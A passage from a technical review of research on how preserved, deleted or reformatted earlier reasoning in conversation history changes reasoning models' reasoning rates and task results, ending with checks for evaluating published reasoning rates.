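| Easier requests | A message gets the same amount of reasoning alone as it does in the conversation. |

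Rodionov and colleagues used the same problems in every condition, so easier requests can't explain their results. In ordinary chats, however, later messages often need less work, which may explain a good part of any decline in the reasoning rate.

A request can also become easier because the history already contains the work it needs. Before training their agents, Cheng and colleagues had the model generate later actions repeatedly to measure how far existing reasoning could support them. Such reuse might explain why Qwen3-8B wrote less when its old reasoning stayed in the chat history, since it didn't break more locks as a result. Reuse can't explain why models reasoned less after an unrelated mathematics problem, because that problem gave them nothing useful to reuse.

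There is better evidence that context length affects reasoning. A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text cut Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on MATH-500 by 18%, and longer text cut it by about half. The subject of the text made little difference. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b used 11,876 tokens after a Shakespeare text and 11,055 after a collection of mathematical lemmas and proofs.

But the length of the history can't fully explain its effect. For four of the five models, one earlier exchange shortened reasoning on the science questions more than 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did. Gemini 3 Flash used 3,334 reasoning tokens after the earlier exchange and 10,922 after Shakespeare. Hristov shortened the history and got less reasoning, and the plain-text agents reasoned far more often with the longer history, both the opposite of what length alone would predict.

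The best evidence for a mismatch with training is that Qwen3-8B reasoned on every step in its usual chat format and on few steps in plain text when the history showed only commands. Rodionov and colleagues also tested the idea directly by training the early Olmo checkpoint further on a tenth of its original data, with unrelated text or chat added before about three-quarters of the examples. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation cut the model's reasoning by 40%. Afterwards, the same amount cut it by 9%, although no training example had more than 16,000 tokens of added text.

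So long prompts don't inevitably shorten reasoning. But accuracy in the long chat barely recovered, rising from 89.1% before retraining to 89.8% after, while the retrained model scored 96.1% on the problems alone. The model may have learned to write reasoning of the usual length without getting the usual benefit from it.

Imitation is the simplest explanation for why the plain-text agents stopped reasoning when their recent steps showed none, even though they had an instruction to reason and an example of it. It also fits Hristov's results, in which shortening the earlier reasoning led to shorter reasoning later, while paraphrasing it at the same length made no clear difference. Imitation can't explain the Shakespeare condition, because that prompt contained no earlier replies to imitate. More than one of the four explanations probably applies.

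If an adaptive model skips reasoning on an easy second turn and the software preserves its history, that skip is part of the model's input on the third turn, and the model may imitate it. A conversation that opens with small talk could then have a lower reasoning rate throughout than one that opens with a proof.

Unless the model has been trained to expect it, removing the reasoning from earlier turns could lower the reasoning rate even more, because every earlier reply then looks as if it was written without reasoning. Qwen's template can also add empty reasoning blocks, as Fireworks AI describes, which would make the missing reasoning more visible. Fine-tuning on empty blocks stopped Qwen3-8B from reasoning on chemistry questions, but it is unclear whether reading a few of them has a similar effect.

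A direct test would send an adaptive model the same message after four versions of the same conversation. One version would keep the old reasoning, one would remove it, and the other two would replace it with either empty blocks or irrelevant text of equal length. If the model mostly imitates its earlier turns, the empty blocks should lower the reasoning rate most. If length matters most, the versions with old reasoning and with irrelevant text should give similar rates, both lower than the version with reasoning removed. Running the test on two models, one trained on stripped histories and one on preserved histories, would show how much the effect depends on training.

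### Reports from users

Users have complained that reasoning disappears in long chats. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview thinking UI bug*, one user reports that Google's model usually reasons at the start of a chat and stops after five or six prompts, but that the reasoning reappears when the page is refreshed, which would make the problem a display fault. Another user replies that the model is choosing not to reason and suggests ending each message with a reminder to do so.

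A second thread, *Thinking mode unstable, not working, working 1 time over 20*, contains a similar disagreement. One person blames context length. Others have seen the problem in new chats and on new accounts, though some of those chats already held 45,000 tokens.

These reports are weak evidence. The users couldn't see the text the model received or the number of reasoning tokens it produced, so they couldn't tell a skipped reasoning block from a hidden one. Nobody sent the same message with and without the history. People also post when something goes wrong, so the threads don't show how many long chats went normally. Complaints about gpt-oss have the same problems, and they tend to concern replies after a tool call, so chat length may have little to do with them.

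An April 2026 comment about Claude Code is somewhat stronger evidence, because its author had access to the records. Boris Cherny of Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, had read five transcripts from a dissatisfied user. Every request used high effort, at which Claude is supposed to reason almost always. Yet the model produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

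This confirms that a large adaptive model can skip reasoning when it needs to reason. It doesn't show that the history was the cause, since the comment doesn't compare these requests with the same ones in new sessions. Five transcripts from one complaint also can't establish how often this happens.

### How far the results reach

Models skipped reasoning because of their history in only one of these experiments, which tested two models with eight billion parameters in a format that chat services don't use. The evidence on length covers a wider range of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, and large open ones such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the tasks were mostly mathematics, science questions and artificial planning problems, and Rodionov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown the effect in realistic use.

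Related research leaves a similar gap. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* tested eight open models with old reasoning removed, but it measured task completion and repeated tool calls, not how often the models continued to reason. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) notes that methods for teaching a model when to reason mostly rely on the input question in single-turn settings.

For large adaptive models, there is little evidence on how history changes the reasoning rate beyond the providers' own documents. Anthropic says that developers can continue a conversation that began without reasoning, and needn't add reasoning blocks to old replies. This guidance covers which histories the server accepts, but doesn't cover whether Claude reasons less often after reading them.

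The fault in Claude Code in spring 2026 created something close to an experiment on how history affects the reasoning rate. According to Anthropic, the program was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept doing so on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. Sessions that had crossed the one-hour limit therefore had a different history from the others, with the same model and the same kind of work. Counting reasoning blocks in both groups would give a first estimate of the effect in real use, though people who return after an hour may also ask for different things.

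## How kept or deleted reasoning changes task results

A change in how much a model reasons matters to most users only if it changes the results. Comparing results with and without the earlier reasoning mixes two effects. Deleting the reasoning removes whatever the model had worked out, and it may also change how much the model reasons in its next reply.

An experiment therefore has to vary whether the model reasons in the current turn independently of whether it can read its earlier reasoning. When the user in the train example asks about the next departure, the model could reason again without seeing its earlier sum, or it could read the sum and answer without reasoning again.

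### Reasoning now against reading old reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi designed the file-lock task in *Computation, Not Memory* to separate the two. The file system has three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It sees the state of every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, it gets a message that a background job has switched the lock on one file. The message doesn't include whether that file is now locked or unlocked, but the agent can always work this out because the messages stay in its history in every version of the experiment.

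The main measure is the violation rate:

V = (attempts to move or delete a locked file) ÷ (all attempts to move or delete a file still in its original folder)

Two differences then give the two effects:

effect of reasoning now = V(no reasoning, only commands kept) − V(reasoning, only commands kept)

effect of keeping reasoning = V(reasoning, only commands kept) − V(reasoning, old reasoning kept)

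Neither history in the first comparison contains old reasoning, and both agents in the second reason at every step.

| Agent and history | Violations, Qwen3-8B | Violations, Qwen3.5-9B | Tasks completed, Qwen3-8B | Tasks completed, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, only commands kept | 22.8% | 15.2% | 44% | 35% |
| Reasoning, only commands kept | 1.9% | 4.8% | 76% | 53% |
| Reasoning, visible replies kept | 2.3% | 3.7% | 74% | 53% |
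| Reasoning, replies and reasoning kept | 1.4% | 3.4% | 76% | 65% |

For Qwen3-8B, reasoning at the current step cut violations by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning cut them by another 0.5 points, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two reductions were 10.4 and 1.4 points.

The content of the reasoning matters as well as its length. On 400 saved histories, Qwen3-8B broke a lock in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and in 6% with its own reasoning. The rate was 47% when a row of dots of the same length replaced that reasoning.

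### Where old reasoning still helps

The paper's title fairly summarizes the violation rates but not task completion. Keeping old reasoning raised Qwen3.5-9B's completion rate by 12.7 points, compared with 18 points for reasoning at the current step. Most of the gain seems to come from the agent leaving the report file locked more often. The instruction to do so was in every prompt, so the agent never lost access to it.

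Old reasoning also helped agents that weren't currently reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi took saved decisions and had the models issue the next command without reasoning first. Qwen3-8B broke a lock in 5.25% of decisions when the history contained only commands, and in 1.25% when its old reasoning was restored. Qwen3.5-9B went from 9.75% to 1.25%. Some of this improvement came from doing less, though. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files when it relied on old reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh from a history of commands.

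The result also changed in longer sessions, with sixteen steps and seven lock changes. Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% when it reasoned but the history kept only its commands, and 1.7% when the history kept its old reasoning. Keeping the old reasoning also raised its completion rate from 67% to 75%. Real coding sessions can run to hundreds of steps, so the eight-step result may understate the value of old reasoning in them.

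### Notes that go out of date

Old reasoning can also mislead a model, because it describes the situation at the time of writing. Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points per model where an earlier reply correctly stated that a file was unlocked, then announced a change that locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when it could read its old replies, and in 10 when it could read only its commands.

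Reasoning at the current step reduced the errors from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file's lock had changed earlier in the session, so the model may have confused the new announcement with an old one. In a rerun, numbering the announcements cut the errors from 26 to 13, which supports this explanation.

The notes were useful when the facts had not changed. Keeping a note that correctly described a file as locked cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 19 to 3. Whether stripping the history helps or hurts an agent that has stopped reasoning therefore depends on how often the facts change.

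### When the reasoning is the only record

In the file-lock task, the agent can always reconstruct the contents of its old reasoning, but in other tasks that reasoning may hold the only copy of a plan or conclusion. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested this in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) by having an agent continue from the same point in a task with different parts of its reasoning removed.

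| Reasoning in the history | Score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.872 |
| Only the most recent block | 0.872 |
| All except the most recent block | 0.760 |
| None | 0.675 |

In a separate case, clearing the agent's reasoning after it had written the relevant code to disk left the score unchanged at 0.759. The reasoning seems to matter until its result exists elsewhere, such as in a file or a tool's output.

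Complete runs seemed to give the opposite result. On 80 long tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut token use by 63%. But nearly two-thirds of the gain came from the 20 security tasks, where the score rose by 23 points, while coding scores barely changed. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the security score, by 20 points. If deleting so little helps almost as much as deleting everything, the amount of old reasoning probably wasn't the problem.

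The pattern was the same across the full set of 260 tasks, where Wang and colleagues removed up to 80% of each step's reasoning, starting with the passages most predictable to a second model. Security scores rose by 22.9 points, while scores in the other three areas fell by 2.2 to 6.4 points. The average still rose by 1.9 points, which would have misled someone using the agent for code.

### One deletion, eight models

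*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* has the widest comparison of models. It used the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a model works through two to eight user requests with simulated tools. Eight open models from five developers ran the tasks under three conditions:

- The history keeps all old reasoning.
- The history loses the reasoning from every earlier turn but keeps it in the current tool loop, as many chat templates do.
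- The history loses the reasoning from only the first 40% of turns.

Each model ran three times per condition with different random seeds, for a total of 72 sets of results. Five models attempted all 794 tasks and three attempted 200. The benchmark's official program checked the outcomes and received no information about the condition. The loss from deletion is the success rate with all reasoning kept minus the rate with earlier turns' reasoning deleted, so a negative loss means the model did better with that reasoning deleted.

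| Model | All kept | Earlier turns deleted | First 40% deleted | Cost of deletion, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | +51.3 (47.2 to 55.3) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | +16.5 (13.1 to 20.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | +1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.1) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.6) |
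| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | −0.5 (−3.2 to 2.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | −3.1 (−5.8 to −0.4) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | −3.9 (−5.1 to −2.9) |

Model size doesn't predict how many points a model loses. Of the three 32B models, one lost 51.3 points, one lost 1.3 and one gained 0.2. The gain for R1-Distill-14B is real but of little practical use, because the model still failed 95% of the tasks.

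Baichuan succeeded in only 3 of 573 sessions after its reasoning was deleted. Lost information alone doesn't seem to explain this, since the model should still have managed the easier tasks. A mismatch with its training might explain the failures, but the study didn't test the cause.

### Is it a property of the model?

For the two models whose scores collapsed, the paper's title is mostly accurate. Both lost many points under all three random seeds, and neither did better without its reasoning on any of the four kinds of task. The losses still varied widely. Baichuan lost 64.7 points on the basic tasks but only 7.8 on tasks with a missing tool, which it would often have failed even with its reasoning.

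For models with an overall effect near zero, whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the task. GLM-Z1-32B lost 1.3 points overall but gained 2.7 on tasks with a missing tool, and the 95% interval for that gain excludes zero. This is only weak evidence against a broad reading of the study's title, because five models with small effects on four kinds of task give twenty such intervals. Two of them exclude zero, and about one should by chance.

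The study's formal definition of sensitivity is narrower than its title. It describes a property of a model version under a fixed kind of task, scoring method and sampling procedure, and it requires a new measurement when the model or the kind of task changes. This narrower claim is reasonable. A developer can't assume that deleting reasoning would lower scores in a customer-service chat by the 51 points measured for Baichuan.

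The claim that the amount of reasoning deleted doesn't matter rests on one model, Qwen3-32B. On 200 tasks, it scored 56.5% with nothing deleted, 55.0% with everything deleted, and between 53.0% and 56.0% with partial deletion. Baichuan lost 37 points when reasoning was deleted from only the first 40% of turns, and another 14 when it was deleted from the rest, so the amount evidently mattered for that model.

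### Repeated calls and silent failures

The way a model works can change a lot without much change in its final success rate. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* also counted the sessions in which a model repeated an identical tool call, and describes three signs of deletion.

Some models get stuck in loops, repeating the same call. R1-Distill-14B repeated a call in 17% of sessions with its reasoning kept, 23% with earlier turns deleted, and 66% with the first 40% deleted. In one session, it listed the contents of the same directory 418 times.

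Other models fail by stopping before the task is finished. In one example, Baichuan made only one of the four calls it needed. GLM-Z1-9B repeated itself less often after its reasoning was deleted (8% of sessions, down from 15%) because it tended to stop early. A developer who checked the logs for repeated calls would have missed this failure and might have thought the model had improved.

The third sign is compensation, in which the model redoes the lost work and still succeeds. The main example is a task that Qwen3-8B finished in six calls with its reasoning kept and 410 with it deleted. The study takes this as evidence that the model was rebuilding its plan, but the 410 calls could also be a loop that happened to end in success. Qwen3-8B's overall rate of repeated calls rose by less than two points.

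Deleting part of the reasoning sometimes hurt results more than deleting all of it. Deleting reasoning from only the early turns lowered GLM-Z1-32B's score by 5.3 points, while deleting it from every previous turn lowered the score by 1.3. A model may be able to continue a history more easily when its form is consistent than when it changes partway.

### Formatting can matter more

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, also tested kept reasoning on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Keeping old reasoning improved Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by roughly 3 to 5 points, and they report a general range of 2 to 5 points. In the deletion study, however, Qwen3-8B scored half a point lower when its old reasoning was kept.

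Chance may explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues ran five models with ten random seeds each and found that multi-turn scores could deviate by up to about 3 points because of the seed alone. The deletion study's three runs of Qwen3-8B with all reasoning kept varied more, with 231, 286 and 302 successes out of 794, or 29% to 38%. Variation this large makes an effect of a few points hard to detect.

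The chat template is another possible cause. The deletion study passed every request through each model's official template, and Qwen3's template removes the reasoning of earlier turns by default. Unless the study's software overrode this default, the Qwen3 models received the same history in both conditions. That would explain why deletion had little effect on all three, and why the amount deleted made no difference to Qwen3-32B. It wouldn't affect the results for Baichuan, which clearly received different histories.

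In tests by Liu and colleagues, the format of the conversation affected scores more than whether old reasoning was kept. Some researchers put the whole conversation, including tool results and reasoning, into one long user message. Sending the same information as separate messages in the model's own chat format raised scores by 6 to 8 points.

Keeping old reasoning seems to matter less in ordinary dialogue. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash in four kinds of simulated conversation. One was Sotopia, in which two characters pursue private social goals. In the others, the model supported someone in distress, asked for a charity donation, or haggled over a price as the buyer.

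| Outcome | Old reasoning removed | Old reasoning kept | Dialogue as tool calls, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia goal score | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support, 0 to 4 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Average donation | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Buyer's bargaining margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Keeping the reasoning did not improve results on the first three tasks. It improved them slightly in bargaining, probably because it helps to have the model's earlier plan for the price still in context. The differences on Sotopia and the donation task are within the variation between repeated runs.

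In the last column's format, the model made each remark as a tool call and received the other person's reply as the tool's result. It did better on all four outcomes. Chen and colleagues didn't run this format with the old reasoning removed, so the reasoning may have contributed to the gain, but keeping old reasoning in an ordinary chat wasn't enough to produce it. The ablation covers only one model because the other model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Flash, keeps old reasoning only when it uses tools.

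### Figures from developers

Developers report much larger benefits for their own models. In November 2025, the Chinese AI company MiniMax (2025) published scores for its M2 model with earlier reasoning kept and with it discarded.

| Benchmark | Kept | Discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
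| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The effect within one model ranged from 2 to 23 points, which is another reason to doubt that a single number can describe a model's sensitivity. The small effect on software tasks fits Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning can be replaced once its result is in a file.

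MiniMax had a commercial reason to publish these figures, since it recommends its own service in the same post as the best way to run M2. It reports neither margins of error nor the number of runs. Still, a 23-point difference is far larger than the seed variation in the BFCL studies, and a company has little to gain from showing how badly its model does in other people's software. According to the post, many users were running M2 without its earlier reasoning because the widely used OpenAI chat format had no way to send reasoning back to the model.

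A similar dispute arose over ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions. The official test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with that software. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the model scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens.

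OpenAI changed both settings, so the 25-point gain doesn't measure the effect of kept reasoning alone. The newer result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model choose notes to carry forward, and 99.9% with software that both preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied to OpenAI that it uses one standard approach for all official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But testing models with the same software is fair only if their training prepared them equally for it. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept and serves them that way in ChatGPT, so the standard test ran GPT-5.6 Sol under a condition that most of its users never encounter.

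### The Claude Code fault

In spring 2026, some Claude Code users met that condition by accident. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change, released on 26 March, that was intended to make resuming an old session cheaper. After an hour without activity, the server no longer has its saved work on the conversation and must process the whole history again. Clearing the old reasoning at that point would shorten the history. Claude Code was then meant to go back to sending all new reasoning in full.

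Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request made the server keep only the most recent reasoning block. If a user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using tools, the program treated it as a new turn and dropped reasoning from the task in progress too. Claude could still see its edits and commands but not the reasoning behind them.

Users complained that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes this happened because repeatedly deleting the reasoning caused prompt cache misses.

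These symptoms resemble the repeated calls in the deletion study, and they come from real work with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are much larger commercial models. But the post doesn't report how much worse the results were. The fault also overlapped with a change to Claude Code's default effort, which was medium instead of high from 4 March to 7 April. For nearly two weeks, some users therefore had less reasoning per reply as well as missing old reasoning, and either or both could have caused their complaints.

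The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which few tests include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Even with users' reports, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It released the fix on 10 April.

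A long test conversation would not have revealed the fault either, unless the tester had paused for an hour partway through.

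## What to check before trusting a published reasoning rate

Anthropic's tests missed the Claude Code fault, so readers of a published reasoning rate can't assume that the evaluator would have caught a similar one. The checks below are ordered from the request for a reply to the final statistics, because a careful margin of error is useless if the server was running a different model. Anyone with access to the model can run the checks, and a reader with only the paper can look for the answers in its methods section.

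### Model, provider and settings

An evaluator should first record the exact model version, the company serving it, the date, the reasoning setting, and whether that setting is the default.

In their chatbot study, Nepal and colleagues recorded the version string returned with every reply, and it always matched the model they had requested. They also gave the collection dates, 2 September for 11 chatbots and 30 September for the other six. The identifier for Qwen 3.8 Max went out of use after data collection, so nobody can repeat that part of the study under the same name. Their "default" is the one developers get, and they acknowledge that consumer apps may behave differently.

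Two companies can list the same model version but run it differently. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* says that Kimi K2's performance is inconsistent across vendors, and offers a tool to test for this. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool sends a vendor a fixed set of multi-turn requests, then checks the tool calls and the reason each reply ended against those from Moonshot's own service. The tool doesn't compare how often the model reasons, but an evaluator could add that count.

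The serving software matters too. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a survey in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 percentage points across five inference engines, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Of the papers in that survey that released no code, only about 36% named the engine they used. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared engines token by token and found that their outputs diverge much earlier on difficult benchmarks such as GPQA.

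Reasoning settings can also differ between the models in one table. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on following instructions in conversations of up to ten turns. They ran the commercial models with reasoning on and nearly all the open ones with it off. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, so the main ranking partly reflects the settings. The paper states the settings clearly, but someone who copied only the scores would lose them.

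### The text the model read

The next check is to save and read the exact text the model receives on turns one, two and five. Turn one has no history and serves as the baseline. Turn two is the first to contain an earlier reply, so many template faults appear there. Turn five can expose software that keeps only the latest reasoning block, as the faulty version of Claude Code did. That software looks correct on turn two because there is only one old block to keep. If the model uses tools, at least one of the saved turns should include a tool call.

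A person will notice if all the old reasoning is missing, but probably not if one marker is. Fireworks AI therefore compares its own output with the official templates token by token, using single-turn conversations, multi-turn conversations and series of tool calls. It fixes the revision of each official template, so that a later update can't silently change the standard. An evaluator can run a similar test:

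1. Download the model's official chat template and note its revision.
2. Use it to convert the saved messages into tokens.
3. Log the tokens that the server gave the model for the same messages.
4. Find the first position at which the two lists differ.

The evaluator should save the model's input on each turn rather than reconstruct it from the finished conversation. GLM 5.1's official template can change the markers around an earlier reply after a later message arrives, so the same reply may appear in the model's input in two different forms.

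A prompt can match the official template and still be wrong, because the template can have faults. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer trying to fix Kimi K2's tool calls found that the model's template produced a malformed prompt when a message's content arrived in a format it didn't handle. Moonshot AI corrected the template. The developer also found that vLLM sometimes failed to read a correctly written tool call, often because of something earlier in the conversation, which a test with no earlier turns would have missed.

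If a study compares two forms of history, the evaluator should also compare the two inputs. Hristov checked the first pair of requests field by field to confirm that only the earlier reasoning differed. A server can accept reasoning and then delete it, so he used only providers that had been shown to make the old reasoning available to the model. Comparing the final text would show whether the Qwen3 models in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* received two different histories.

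### The counting rule

A published reasoning rate should come with the rule for what counts as reasoning, the denominator, and an explanation of how empty reasoning blocks, truncated replies and failed requests were handled.

A reasoning rate can depend entirely on whether unfinished reasoning blocks count. In one of Verma's experiments, Qwen3-8B had reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens per reply. It used all 256 on reasoning every time and never reached an answer, so its reasoning rate was 100% if unfinished blocks count and 0% if they don't.

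Blank replies need a closer look because truncation doesn't explain all of them. In the chatbot study, 363 of the 407 replies with no visible text had hit the output limit, but the other 44 (11%) had not, and 31 of those came from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Raising the token limit doesn't always help. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small reasoning models 32,000 tokens for each programming task. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the replies used up all 32,000 while still reasoning. Of all the replies that ran out of tokens while reasoning, 94% contained a loop of repeated text, so a higher limit would probably have produced longer loops. These replies do contain reasoning, but an evaluator should report them separately because they gave the user no answer.

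Verma recommends reporting four things with any score: the token limit, the distribution of reply lengths, the share of replies that hit the limit, and the conditions under which the engine stops. All four would also help readers judge a reasoning rate.

Retries can change a result too. Nepal and colleagues tried failed requests up to five times, which is harmless if the failures were server errors. Hristov reran three continuations that had reached the length limit, all with the original, unshortened history. Rerunning such cases can remove the longest reasoning from one side of a comparison, but three out of 174 is too few to matter much, and he also reports the results from first attempts. *Computation, Not Memory* handles truncation simply. If the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, the software closed the reasoning block and asked for the command. Leaving those steps out as a check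 changed the effect of reasoning on Qwen3-8B's violations only from 20.9 points to 21.0.

### Reading the output correctly

Even when the rule is clear, the program that applies it may misread the replies. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (August 2026) describes two scoring errors in a preprint released in May. The later results use corrected parsers and rescored replies. After the corrections, 0.90% of replies with reasoning still had an unreadable format, compared with 0.46% of those without. Both rates are low, but the first is about twice the second, so parsing errors can depend on whether the model reasoned.

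In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the shared test software found no answer in 96% to 98% of Phi-4-Reasoning's replies to GSM8K. Nearly all of the replies contained a reasoning tag. Much of the problem was the format of the model's output, so the accuracy score alone would have made it look unable to do school mathematics.

Software can also make the opposite mistake and miss the reasoning, as easily with Qwen as with DeepSeek V4. According to vLLM's documentation for its Qwen3 parser, older Qwen3 models write the opening tag themselves, but from Qwen3.5 on, the template puts it in the prompt. A program that looks for the tag in the output would therefore report a false drop to 0% between versions. Searching the prompt as well doesn't solve this, because the program would also count the template's empty blocks.

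The evaluator can test the counting program on a few replies with known answers, including one with an empty block, one with an unfinished block and one without an opening tag. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) goes further by adding six faults from a real case to working test software, one at a time, and measuring how far each one distorts the results on the same data.

Someone should also read a sample of real replies, because invented cases cover only the faults that the evaluator has thought of. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, initially recorded 168 cases in which a model answered a question wrongly both with and without being given the relevant rule. People who read the replies found that many were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". After the benchmark's developers added answer options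 to nine of the questions and ran every model again, 77 cases remained. For a reasoning rate, a random sample of 50 replies is a reasonable start. If the program has classified all 50 correctly, its true error rate is probably below 6%.

### The rate on each turn

A single reasoning rate for whole conversations can hide a steep decline across turns, so the evaluator should report the rate for each turn. To find out why the rate changes, the evaluator can test each form of conversation history with different numbers of earlier turns, using the same numbers for each form and keeping the last request the same.

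| Earlier reasoning | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Removed | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Replaced by empty blocks | 80% | 62% | 35% |

Reading across a row shows the effect of more earlier turns, and reading down a column shows the effect of the form of history. Turn one has no history, so any difference in that column must come from chance or a software fault. In this example, the number of turns has little effect when the old reasoning is kept, so most of the decline comes from removing it. An evaluator who tested only with the old reasoning removed would have seen a drop from 80% to 50% and might have blamed the length of the conversation.

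*Computation, Not Memory* used part of this crossed design when it restored or removed the old reasoning behind saved decisions, and the same method works for a reasoning rate. One weakness is that all the saved histories came from sessions in which the agent could read its old reasoning. An agent that couldn't read it might have acted differently earlier and produced a different history. The crossed design is therefore good for finding causes, but the headline rate should come from complete conversations that the model had under default serving.

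A scripted history is still useful as a second test if the evaluator says who wrote it. In one half of *COMPLEXIF*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the earlier replies, and Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that it could solve. It scored highest on that half and was also one of the three judges, although the ranking hardly changed when the researchers compared judges. Its lead may be genuine, but the other 13 models continued conversations that Claude had written.

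### A screen with two runs

Developers who control the conversation history can test whether deleting old reasoning harms their own application. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* proposes two runs of 200 tasks each, one that keeps the old reasoning and one that deletes it from earlier turns. Together, the runs take about a day on two processors. The developer then subtracts one success rate from the other and calculates the margin of error, which is about 9.6 points either way with 200 tasks per run.

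The proposed rule is to keep the reasoning only if the whole interval for the loss lies above 10 points, which requires a measured loss of roughly 20 points. A model that really loses 15 points would meet this standard only about 17% of the time, so the developer would usually delete its reasoning. The screen can detect a collapse, but this rule is too permissive for anyone who would mind losing 15 points. A more cautious developer could keep the reasoning unless the whole interval lies below 10 points.

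Results from smaller tests are less reliable. In an earlier measurement with 40 tasks and three random seeds, GLM-Z1-32B scored 53.3% with its reasoning and 43.3% without it, a difference of 10 points. With 794 tasks, the difference was 1.3 points.

The same two runs can measure the reasoning rate with almost no extra work, since the replies already exist. Liu and colleagues and the deletion study disagree about Qwen3-8B, which suggests that results don't transfer well, so each developer has to do the runs on their own software.

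### The margin of error

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 conversations of five turns each and finds reasoning in 600 of the 1,000 replies. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000) = 3.0 percentage points.

This assumes the replies are independent, but replies in the same conversation share a topic, a user and a history. If a model has been reasoning so far, it will probably reason again.

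Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-conversation correlation, ρ. It is 0 if replies in one conversation are no more alike than replies from different ones, and 1 if they are all the same. Suppose ρ is 0.5. If one reply contains reasoning, there is then an 80% chance that any other reply in that conversation does too, compared with 60% overall. For conversations of m replies, the design effect is

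1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The 1,000 replies therefore carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the margin of error grows in proportion to the square root of the design effect, so here it is 5.3 points instead of 3.0.

More conversations narrow the margin much faster than longer ones do, as these figures for the same rate and correlation show.

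| Conversations | Turns in each | Replies | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 5.3 points |
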